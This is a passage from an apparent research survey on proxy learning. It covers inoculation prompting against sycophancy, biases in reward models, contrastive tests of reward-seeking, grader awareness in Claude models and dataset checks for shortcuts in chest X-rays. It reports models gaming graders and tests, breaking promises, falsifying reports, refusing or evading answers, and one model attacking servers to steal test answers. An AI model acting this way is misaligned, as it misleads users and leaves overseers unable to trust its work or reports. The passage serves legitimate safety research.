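Further training without such cases can strengthen the habit of agreeing. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trained sycophantic models further to give consistent outputs, mostly using their own answers as labels. Sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs. A separate experiment used an outside reward model to select which of the model's answers to train on, and sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, though by only 1.5 points on average. Earlier preference training gave some protection. Consistency training raised sycophancy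 by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but left the instruction-tuned versions almost unchanged.

### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to change what a model learns from flawed data without correcting the data. They added an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, left the target responses unchanged, and removed the request at test time. For the GCD problems, one such request was "Behave as if the above solution is correct."

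The idea is that training changes a model only where its output differs from the target. If the request already makes the model agree with the user, there is little error to correct, so training is less likely to turn agreement into a general habit. Similarly, in the linear model of the X-rays, a feature that already supplied the required output left no error from which the model could learn to use the drain.

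Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula. Let T₀ be how strongly the model shows a trait before training, T_s how strongly it shows the trait before training when the prompt requests it, and T* how strongly the target responses show it. After training with the request, the level of the trait under an ordinary prompt is approximately

T₀ + k(T* − T_s),

where k is the fraction of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model agrees with wrong users 20 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent when asked to, and the training data teach it to agree always. Ordinary training would raise its agreement to 100 per cent. With k = 1, training with the request would raise it only to 20 + (100 − 90) = 30 per cent.

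In a test with GPT-4.1 mini and traits such as playfulness and brevity, k was consistently close to 1. But when the target responses were both empathetic and playful, requesting playfulness during training kept the model from learning either trait, because the request also made its answers more empathetic. The formula is harder to apply to the GCD data, which contain no responses to users who are wrong and so do not determine T*. Applying it there requires assuming that the model would otherwise generalize from agreeing with correct users to agreeing with any user.

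*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the explanation. It finds that inoculation prompts reduce the loss on training data that show the unwanted trait, as we would expect if the prompt already accounts for the trait.

The request also identifies the proxy behaviour for the model. The data do not contain this information, so a developer must know the proxy before training.

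### Results on arithmetic and restaurant reviews

Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 1,000 examples of the GCD problems. Most training prompts that said the user was correct, or told the model to act as if the user were correct, reduced its agreement with wrong users. Most of these prompts also slightly reduced accuracy on GCD problems where the user proposed no answer. Training normally and then warning the model at test time that the user might be wrong reduced agreement with wrong users only slightly.

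The exact wording mattered a great deal. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the request quoted above made it much less effective. Asking the model to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement, so the method seems to suppress little beyond what the prompt names. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper on the same technique, reports similar sensitivity. Calling the assistant "malicious" during training almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while calling it "evil" had much less effect.

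Wichers and colleagues also tested the method on restaurant reviews, which Llama 3 8B had to score from 0 to 4. They filtered the training reviews much like those described earlier, so that reviews mentioning ambiance scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored lower. The test data reversed this pattern. Each prompt also listed the topics the review mentioned, which made the proxy easy to find. Ambiance fully screens off sentiment when the model only has to choose between the upper and lower ranges, but the model still needs sentiment to tell a 3 from a 4.

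The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the filtered data. Prompts that described the pattern, for example that reviews in the ambiance category had higher sentiment, worked better than instructions to score those reviews higher. Prompts about food or shoe size did much worse. The method also worked when food was the proxy and the prompts did not list the topics.

The researchers also found that they could choose a prompt before training by measuring how strongly it produced the unwanted behaviour. The correlation between this measurement and the prompt's later success was 0.90 for the reviews but only 0.57 for the GCD problems. Three prompts produced a lot of sycophancy before training but still worked poorly as inoculation.

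### Objections to inoculation prompting

One objection is that a model might learn to behave one way when a particular sentence is present and another way when it is absent, whatever the sentence says. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that fixed but irrelevant training prompts can also keep traits from spreading to ordinary prompts, and that varying the wording weakens this effect. Wichers and colleagues had tried irrelevant instructions, such as "Answer in English", and found them much less effective than requests for the unwanted behaviour. The content of the prompt therefore matters, but some of the measured benefit may come simply from changing the prompt between training and test.

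Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* warns that the unwanted behaviour can also return under prompts that merely resemble the inoculation prompt. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* (Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues, 2026) compares inoculation with preventative steering on the GCD problems. Preventative steering adds a direction for sycophancy to the model's internal activations during training and removes it afterwards. It left less sycophancy than inoculation did, both under ordinary prompts and when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, but it did worse than inoculation when they derived the direction from prompts unlike the training task.

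A more serious objection is that a model can stop agreeing with wrong answers without starting to correct them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, rebuilt the GCD test to rule out other shortcuts. It tested 16 inoculation prompts in two positions, with four random seeds each. Placing the prompt after the user's message reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.9 points on average, and by 55.3 points for the most effective prompt. But in every condition, fewer than 0.6 per cent of responses genuinely corrected the user.

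Instead, the models refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided committing to one, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false answer or reasoning. These behaviors appeared whenever agreement fell by at least 10 points. In the study, a prompt's effect before training also only weakly predicted its success, so the quick method of selecting prompts by that effect may be of little use here.

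These results do not contradict those of Wichers and colleagues, who measured how often the model confirmed wrong answers and, separately, how often it solved problems when the user proposed no answer. Neither score shows whether the model gave the right answer when the user proposed a wrong one. A model could do well on both if it solved problems when asked directly but evaded the question when the user was wrong.

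### Disputing users who are right

A small comparison from 2026 shows another way to score well. It used Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and the same training, in which the user was always correct. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model agreed with wrong users 52 per cent of the time. Inoculation with a strong prompt, which told the model to praise the user and agree whether or not the answer was correct, reduced this to 5 per cent.

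The other method started from the model that was already sycophantic. It interrupted conversations to ask the model what mattered in the situation, then trained it only on its answers. Agreement with wrong users fell to 2 per cent, the better result on that measure, but this model also disputed correct users 54 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the inoculated model and 13 per cent for the model before any fine-tuning. If right and wrong users are equally common, the inoculated model gave the right verdict about 90 per cent of the time and the other model about 70 per cent. A model that disputed everyone would show no sycophancy but would be right only 50 per cent of the time.

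The inoculated model was easier to make sycophantic again. In a separate test, the instruction "Always agree with the user" raised its agreement with wrong users from 12 to 97 per cent, and the other model's from 0 to 37 per cent. Obeying such an instruction is arguably not a failure, but the result shows that the inoculated model's low score depended on the prompt. The whole comparison used one model, one random seed and one arithmetic task, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

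### What a test of sycophancy has to measure

The usual measure of sycophancy is how often a model agrees with users who are wrong, but this cannot distinguish a model that checks answers from one that refuses to give any. The table shows how five simple rules would score if a model applied them without error.

| Rule | Agrees with wrong users | Confirms right users | Gives wrong users the right answer |
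|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always dispute, without an answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never commit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Check, then only accept or reject | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Check, then accept or correct | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The first column separates only the rule that always agrees from the other four. Adding users who are right exposes the models that dispute everyone or never commit, and only the last column shows whether the model gives the correct answer. A test also needs direct questions with no proposed answer, since a model may accept a wrong answer only because it cannot solve the problem.

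A grader's categories can hide the same differences. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* included all three kinds of question, but when the user was wrong, its automated judge had to choose between "AGREED" and "CORRECTED", with no category for refusals. The Qwen comparison excluded responses without a verdict from its sycophancy rate and counted any rejection as a success. Its 5 per cent rate therefore means that the inoculated model rejected 95 per cent of the wrong answers on which it gave a verdict, but it does not measure how often the model supplied the right answer.

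The same issue arises when a user challenges an answer the model has already given. A model that never changes its answer will resist false objections, but it will also ignore valid ones. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested assistants for both resistance to pressure and selective updating, and found that a model that was willing to revise its answers did not necessarily revise the right ones.

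## How do a grader's preferences replace the task?

A grader can be a human rater who rewards agreement, a program that runs tests on a model's code, or a language model that scores answers against written instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from the grader's score. So on every graded episode (one attempt at a task, followed by a score), "do what the grader rewards" predicts the score at least as well as "do what the developers want".

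### Why this proxy always screens off the intended aim

Let C be whether an output does what the developers want, S whether it meets the grader's criteria, and Y the reward. The grader computes Y from S, so the graph is C → S → Y and I(Y;C|S) = 0, meaning that once S is known, C gives no further information about the reward. This follows from the definition of S, whereas the drain example depends on every collapsed lung in the data happening to have a drain. Random grading mistakes don't change this, as long as they are unrelated to C.

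Suppose a model attempts 1,000 programming tasks and a program grades each attempt by running tests. On 970 tasks, the tests accept exactly the solutions the developers would accept. On each of the other 30, a faulty test rejects every correct solution and accepts a wrong one. A model that always writes what the developers want earns 970 rewards, 30 fewer than a model that always writes what passes. As with the rater, the reward follows the proxy when the proxy and the developers' judgment differ.

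If the developers repair the 30 tests, both models earn 1,000 rewards. Training no longer favours the wrong aim, but it doesn't favour the right one either, as with the drain that is always present. With a perfect grader, the only cases that separate the two aims are therefore those where nobody is grading or where the grader has changed, such as after deployment.

Whether a model learns this proxy depends on what it can detect. It may learn a surface cue that the grader favours, such as length, a confident tone or formatting. Learning a cue requires no concept of a grader, but a single cue usually predicts only part of the reward. Or the model may believe that its output will be scored, work out what would score well, and produce that. The agent in CoinRun could not have done this, but a language model could, because its training data includes a great deal about tests, grading and reinforcement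 learning. Beliefs about the grader are a more flexible proxy than any surface cue, because they can still predict the reward when the criteria change.

### Surface cues in reward models

To measure how much a cue matters, researchers change it while keeping the content fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five reward models, four of which were recent and close to the best available. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they paired a correct answer with a wrong one of similar length, about 170 to 180 words. They then had a language model lengthen the correct answer, to about 480 words on average, without changing the result. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length.

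The sycophancy test changed the user's message. It used only questions on which the reward model had scored the right answer highest. The reward model then scored the same answers again with a suggestion from the user, either right or wrong, added to the message.

| Reward model | Prefers correct answer, original length | Prefers correct answer, lengthened | Sides with user who is wrong | Sides with user who is right |
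|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The older model favours long answers so strongly that it has the best score in the second column, although at the original length it does no better than chance. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. Padding can make a longer answer worse, but it hardly justifies ranking a correct answer below a wrong one.

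The last two columns suggest that not every change of ranking is sycophancy. The older model agrees with right and wrong users about equally often, so the user's suggestion may only disrupt its scoring. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of sycophancy. It nearly always agrees with a user who is right, but when the user is wrong, it also abandons in more than half of cases an answer it had ranked first.

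Tone affects reward models' preferences at least as much as length does. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". On average, the reward models preferred a correct answer to a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer was hedged. When both versions were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the unhedged one more than 99 per cent of the time on the mathematics questions, so training a model against it would reward sounding certain.

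Rewriting an answer can introduce unintended changes, such as a different style. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reduced this problem by comparing two rewrites, one made by having a model lengthen an answer and the other by having it shorten the lengthened version. A standard reward model scored 24.6 per cent on these pairs, where 50 would mean that length had no effect, while a version trained to attend to the user's request scored 48.0. The paper doesn't define which choice counts as correct, so the result shows a strong effect of length but not its direction. The standard model also scored exactly 50 per cent when choosing between a long answer that stayed on topic and one that drifted off it.

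Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tested whether a reward model would learn a planted cue. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred answers in a training set and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. If they added it independently to each answer, then in pairs where only one answer had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94 per cent of the time. In the test set, they added the phrase to preferred and rejected answers at equal rates. A standard reward model got 59.2 per cent of the test pairs right, 11.4 percentage points lower than one trained and tested without the phrase. Yang and colleagues describe the phrase as sycophantic, but it doesn't agree with anything the user has said, so the experiment is better evidence about stock phrases than about deference.

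Written rules don't necessarily prevent these biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model told to judge by the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. Its ratings of identical content also differed depending on whether the user claimed to like or dislike the content, and increasing the penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced this difference.

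Correcting for a grader's preference for one cue can shift a model's behaviour towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted a penalty that grew with the length of the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. The model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, although its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty neither made the answers more confident nor reduced accuracy on the open-ended questions. A likely reason is that the reward model already gave hedged answers lower scores, and removing a hedge also shortens the answer.

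Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of audit answers can show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another cue, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The audit tests how the corrected reward model ranks existing answers, while training searches for new answers that it scores highly. Developers therefore need to optimise a model against the corrected reward, then measure the correctness of its answers and several cues in them. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported the evidence needed to show that the correction had worked.

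All these tests need someone to propose a cue. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose cues, and accepts a proposal only if adding the cue raises one answer's score and removing it lowers another's.

### Measuring beliefs about the grader

A model that reasons about its grader may use no fixed cue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray metadata indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about this and answers 4.

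Such reasoning is informative when it appears, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a test and do whatever it thinks the real evaluator wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks that treated a false claim as fact.

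One set of documents concerned Python code, in which a programmer can build a list with a for-loop, which takes several lines, or a list comprehension, which takes one. Suppose the documents imply only that graders reward comprehensions, and the model then writes more of them. It may be seeking reward, but it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or it may write more of them simply because the documents mentioned them so often.

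To separate these explanations, the researchers trained two copies of the same model. In one copy's training documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and another authority prefers for-loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The other authority is the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences.

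If f is the feature, G the grader and D the other authority, the measure is

grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate_f(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where rate_f is how often the outputs show f and not its opposite. Some invented cases show what the subtraction does.

| Invented model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when the other authority does | Grader gap |
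|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Always follows the other authority | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Likes comprehensions whoever prefers them | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Sides with the grader somewhat more often | 60% | 40% | +20 points |

A general preference for comprehensions cancels out, and so does any effect of reading about them, since both sets of documents discuss both styles. The model also can't satisfy the other authority by following the grader. The comparison with the user is therefore the most informative. When the other authority is an EU regulation, a model might still treat the grader's preferences as evidence of what users want.

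The grader's preference is S, and the other authority's preference stands in for C. Ordinary training cannot separate the two, so the experiment creates cases where they differ by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same.

### Results from an o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run in the lineage of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three stylistic choices: comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to rise from early to late checkpoints. When they instead compared two other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero and changed comparatively little.

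The comparison between other authorities makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more obedient to everyone. But they may have absorbed the documents more thoroughly. In that case, a constant preference for the grader would produce a growing gap, while indifference between the user and the leadership would still produce none. Measuring how firmly each checkpoint believed the documents would help distinguish a stronger preference from a stronger belief.

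Because the choice of quotation marks has no moral significance, the researchers also tested honesty. In these documents, either the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time with the documents in which the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent with those in which the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

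When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint was dishonest less often than the early one (9 per cent against 24). A developer who ran only evaluations of this kind would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

The researchers had no independent way of knowing how strongly the o3 checkpoints sought reward, so they checked the method on models whose training suggested what the result should be. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models to exploit flaws in the grading of coding tasks. On the choice between comprehensions and for-loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to exploit graders. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15, and Redwood had independently judged that this model had learned to exploit graders less strongly. The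 documents never mentioned the exploits either model had learned.

This is encouraging but indirect, because a model can exploit a grader without seeking reward. For example, it can learn to skip difficult tests as a fixed trick, without any belief about who is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues therefore also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version sided with the authority it had learned to please, and the one trained to please the grader favoured it over the user by 81 points. On most of the broader coding evaluations, the version trained to please users sided with neither the user nor the grader, or slightly with the grader. The ordinary model already leaned towards the grader, so a gap of zero between grader and user is not a natural baseline for a finished model.

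### Awareness of graders in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has looked for a related phenomenon, awareness of a grader, inside its own models and reported the results in system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. Højmark and colleagues cite the Claude Opus 4.8 card, which reports that a monitor reading the model's internal activations detected this awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.

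The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that awareness of the grader was common in some training environments, even when the model didn't mention it. It was considerably more common in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. Anthropic found this using a tool that translates activations into ordinary language, and simpler detectors trained on contrasting pairs of examples gave similar results. Most of the time the model seemed only to believe that it would be graded, but in some cases it appeared to choose actions to satisfy the grader.

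Anthropic then weakened these internal representations while the model worked. The model earned less reward and showed some of the habits that graders encouraged less often, mostly those of style and presentation. Anthropic saw no sharp rise in misbehaviour. The representations were also less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. However, making the training environments look more like real use changed some of the coding habits while only modestly reducing the model's awareness of the grader, so this awareness cannot explain all of those habits.

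A model can know that a grader exists and still ignore it, so these results don't measure reward-seeking directly. They do show that the model has the beliefs needed for reward-seeking during training, and that these beliefs affect some of what it does.

### Reflexes or the pursuit of reward?

A critic who uses these models daily argues that most of their bad habits are reflexes, meaning behaviours that earned reward in training and that the model now repeats whatever the circumstances. A model that pursued reward would change its behaviour when it learned that something else would score better. Claude Fable 5's verbal mannerisms look like reflexes by this test. When a user explains that a mannerism is irritating, the model can agree, describe accurately why it fails, and then use it again in the same reply. A model trying to please the user, or a judge who could see the user's reaction,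 would stop using it.

The critic accepts that models can also pursue reward flexibly. The clearest example is an OpenAI model that chained together several attacks on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. No fixed habit could do that, since each step depended on the result of the previous one. Yet the critic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't cheat in ordinary work, even though it cheated so much in tests by the evaluation organisation METR that it could not receive a meaningful score. The proposed explanation is that a model pursues reward when its situation resembles a graded episode and behaves differently otherwise.

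An informal comparison supports this. When the critic gave Claude a task and a running score from an automated judge, Claude found ways to raise the score that missed the point of the task. When the critic instead showed Claude the judge's rubric, without scores, as a guide to what was wanted, the results were much better.

A researcher on the contrastive study replied that the critic relies too heavily on personal experience. Other users report that models exploit loopholes fairly regularly in everyday coding, and the researcher finds the growing evidence across several models hard to reconcile with the view that reflexes are the main explanation. The researcher also doubts that good behaviour on open-ended work shows much about how models behave without a grader. Developers probably train on such work too, using other models to grade it against rubrics, so a model that designs software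 well for a user may be doing what a grader once rewarded.

By the end of the exchange, the disagreement was narrower than it first appeared. Both sides accept that models adapt to graders in some settings, but they disagree about how often this happens in ordinary use and whether the everyday faults have the same cause as the elaborate cheating.

Researchers could test this by applying the contrastive method to the faults themselves. They could train one copy of a released model on documents in which graders reward overstating how much work is finished and users want honesty, and another copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. Both copies should overstate equally often if overstatement is a reflex, but at different rates if it is a way of seeking reward. The o3 results don't settle this, because they come from unfinished checkpoints and, apart from the honesty tests, concern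 coding style choices that no one considers faults.

If the critic's explanation is right, the gap should also be large when a prompt looks like a scored test and small when it looks like ordinary work. Researchers would have to vary task length separately, because graded episodes tend to be long and unsupervised, while ordinary work involves frequent corrections from a person. Supervision might therefore explain the difference better than the appearance of a test. Running the same tasks with and without a visible score, and with and without regular human feedback, would distinguish the two explanations.

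A small gap would support the reflex view only if the model had believed the documents. A coauthor of the study expects that false documents may stop convincing more capable models, which would be better at noticing claims that conflict with what they already know. Both copies would then behave alike even if the model were seeking reward.

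## Can dataset checks and causal discovery find the proxy before training?

A developer who already suspects a particular proxy can often confirm it in the data before training. The simplest checks count how often the proxy or the intended cause occurs without the other. Causal discovery tries to infer from patterns of independence which variables cause the label. It can reveal that a labeller worked from the proxy, but it fails when the proxy is an exact copy of the intended cause.

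### Overlap tables

An overlap table cross-tabulates the proxy and the intended cause to show which combinations are missing. Suppose a developer has two large collections of X-rays with the same proportions as the invented ones above. The developer draws 300 X-rays at random from each, and a radiologist records the state of the lung and whether a drain is visible.

| Lung | Drain | Expected images (drain usual) | Expected images (drain always) |
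|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Yes | 120 | 150 |
| Collapsed | No | 30 | 0 |
| Sound | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Sound | No | 147 | 150 |

The two zeros are the warning sign, but an empty cell in a sample of 300 shows only that the combination probably makes up less than 1 per cent of the collection, by the 3/n bound.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare combinations. If the labels are accurate, they already record the state of the lung, so the developer can look for drains only in the images labelled "sound". Some checks don't need a radiologist. For the early COVID-19 networks, developers could have tabulated repository against diagnosis from the file list alone, and two cells of the table would have been empty.

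Even when the table is full, the labels can still follow the proxy, as they do in the rated answers. To detect this, the developer has to add the approval rate for each combination of correctness and agreement, and someone other than the rater has to judge correctness.

### Estimating what the intended cause adds

The extended table also gives an estimate of I(Y;C|S). Write n(y,c,s) for the number of examples with each combination of values, and leave out a letter to mean the total over that variable. A standard statistic for testing conditional independence is

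G² = 2 Σ n(y,c,s) ln[ n(y,c,s) n(s) / (n(y,s) n(c,s)) ].

Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, note that G² is proportional to conditional mutual information. With n examples, G² equals about 1.39n times the estimated I(Y;C|S) in bits. If C adds no information about Y once S is known, and all three variables are yes-or-no, G² exceeds 5.99 in about 5 per cent of large samples.

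For the 1,000 X-rays where the drain is usual, G² is about 630, so the lung clearly adds information. Where the drain is always present, G² is zero and the textbook formula gives a p-value of 1, but only because the empty cells mean there are no cases to compare. Developers should check the overlap table before they trust the test.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that C adds nothing because the test found nothing. When the rater looks up one answer in twenty, correctness affects approval slightly, but by a rough calculation a test on 1,000 answers would have a little less than an even chance of detecting the effect. An 80 per cent chance would require about 2,100 answers.

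Testing several suspected proxies together takes far more data than testing them one at a time. Ten yes-or-no proxies have 1,024 combinations of values, so 10,000 images would give about ten per combination on average, and many combinations would have none. Averin and colleagues warn that tests of this kind lose power quickly as the tables of counts become sparse.

### Proxy-only models

Another check is to train a model on the proxy alone, such as the borders of the images, the name of the hospital, or a yes-or-no column for the drain. If this model predicts the label well, the proxy is available in the data for a model to use. The trivial model that ranked X-rays by hospital showed this for pneumonia.

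To find out whether the proxy screens off the intended cause, C, the developer has to compare the proxy-only model's score with that of a model that also receives C, because a high score from the proxy alone does not show this. In the collection where the drain is usual, the best possible accuracy rises from 89 to 100 per cent when the model receives the state of the lung as well as the drain. Adding the intended cause leaves the best possible accuracy at 100 per cent in the dataset where the drain is always present, and at 86 per cent for the rated answers.

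A low score is harder to interpret, because the proxy-only model may have failed to detect the proxy. Testing the model on data known to contain the proxy is one way to check for this.

### Detectors for sharpness and contrast

Some proxies are not recorded in any table. For example, X-ray machines and their software produce images that differ in sharpness and contrast, and cropping an image does not remove these differences. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Ran Zhang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built detectors, which they call shortcut detectives, for these two properties.

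They began with 46,894 normal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, and split them randomly in half. They labeled one half positive and the other negative, then altered the sharpness of every positive image. Since none of the X-rays showed disease and the split was random, a network could tell the halves apart only by sharpness. They trained a second set of detectors the same way, but altered contrast instead of sharpness. For each property, they tried five network designs, from a 2014 convolutional network to recent ones.

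Each detector then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from the Henry Ford hospitals, which supplied both the positives and the negatives. The first test measured how well the detector separated positives from negatives in the original images. The AUC had to be near 0.5, because a detector that could separate them might be responding to the disease, which can itself change the contrast of the lungs. The sharpness detectors scored 0.49 to 0.56 and the contrast detectors 0.47 to 0.49.

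For the second exam, the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one class. Every detector had an AUC of 1.00 when they altered the positives and 0.00 when they altered the negatives. A detector with an AUC of 0 ranks every negative above every positive, so it separates the classes just as well as one with an AUC of 1. This exam rules out the possibility that a detector scores low because it is too weak to notice the property.

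Zhang and colleagues then applied the certified detectors to other collections. They also trained two COVID-19 networks on image sets of similar size, one from COVIDx, the early public collection, and the other from Henry Ford, and tested both elsewhere.

| Collection | Sharpness detector | Contrast detector | Network trained on COVIDx | Network trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 (internal test) | – |
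| Henry Ford | 0.56 (first exam) | 0.48 (first exam) | – | 0.78 (internal test) |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The detectors were trained without any COVID-19 labels, yet they separated the COVIDx classes well. A developer could have learned this before training a network on COVIDx. The COVIDx network fell from a perfect internal score to about 0.6 elsewhere, while the Henry Ford network scored between 0.75 and 0.79 everywhere.

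These results show that the COVIDx network could have relied on sharpness and contrast, but they don't prove that it did. Neither property alone came close to separating the classes perfectly, so the network probably had other proxies too, which may explain part of the failure. It is also unclear how far from 0.5 a score must be to matter. The scores of 0.45 for MIDRC and 0.56 for BIMCV differ from 0.5 by more than sampling error, but the researchers treat both collections as clean. The steady results of the Henry Ford network support that judgment.

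Zhang and colleagues compared 943 generated X-rays with 1,000 real ones from the collection used to train the generator. The generated images looked realistic, but the contrast detector separated them from the real ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.05. If a hospital used only generated images to fill the empty cell for collapsed lungs without drains, contrast could become a new proxy for a collapse.

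### How the PC algorithm works

The checks so far measure how a suspected proxy relates to the label. Causal discovery is meant to recover the graph itself. A standard method is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes its steps, which for three variables are as follows.

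1. Join every pair of variables by an edge without a direction.
2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent.
3. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent once the third is known, provided the third still has an edge to one of them.
4. Suppose A and B have no edge between them but both have an edge to M. If the algorithm removed the A–B edge without conditioning on M, draw the arrows as A → M ← B.

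With more variables, the algorithm conditions on increasingly large sets, then uses further rules to direct some of the remaining edges. Its output is correct in the limit of unlimited data if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones.

### Three worked cases

In the first case, the drain exactly matches the state of the lung, and the label depends on the lung, but a random 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. In the second, the labels have the same errors, and the proxy is a note the radiologist writes on the image after the diagnosis, so it copies the label. In the third, the rater looks only at agreement. All three variables depend on one another in every case, so step 2 removes nothing. Step 3 depends on three quantities.

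| | Drain copies lung | Note copies label | Rater sees only agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | S ← C → Y | C → Y → S | C → S → Y |
| I(Y;C given S), in bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I(Y;S given C), in bits | 0 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| I(C;S given Y), in bits | 0.47 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Edges that remain | C–S | S–Y | C–S and S–Y |

When the drain variable always matches the lung variable, neither improves prediction of the label once the other is known, so the algorithm removes both edges to the label. The resulting graph connects the drain to the lung but shows no causes of the label, even though both predicted it in step 2.

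When a label predicts other variables but ends up with no edges, that contradiction is a sign of exact copying. The developer still can't tell from it which variable is the copy, because swapping the names "lung" and "drain" would leave every number in the data unchanged.

When the note copies the label, the algorithm keeps only the edge between note and label and leaves the lung isolated, as if the disease had nothing to do with the diagnosis. A developer who knows that radiologists write the note after the diagnosis would recognise the mistake and drop the note from the analysis, which restores the edge between lung and label.

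For the rated answers, the algorithm correctly removes the edge between correctness (C) and approval (Y), leaving C–S–Y, where S is agreement. Step 4 does not apply, because the algorithm conditioned on agreement when it removed the edge. The tests don't determine the directions of the remaining edges, but the rater approves an answer only after reading it, which rules out C ← S ← Y. In both remaining graphs, C → S → Y and C ← S → Y, agreement leads to approval and correctness has no direct arrow to approval. Causal discovery can therefore reveal that a labeller is judging by the proxy, provided someone has measured correctness separately.

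When the drain is always present and the labels are accurate, all three variables are copies of one another. The original algorithm then removes the first two edges it tests. When it reaches the last pair, the third variable has no edges left, so step 3 no longer applies and the edge stays. The order of the columns in the data file therefore determines which edge remains. A later version, PC-stable, removes this dependence by updating the list of neighbours only after each round of tests, so here it would remove all three edges.

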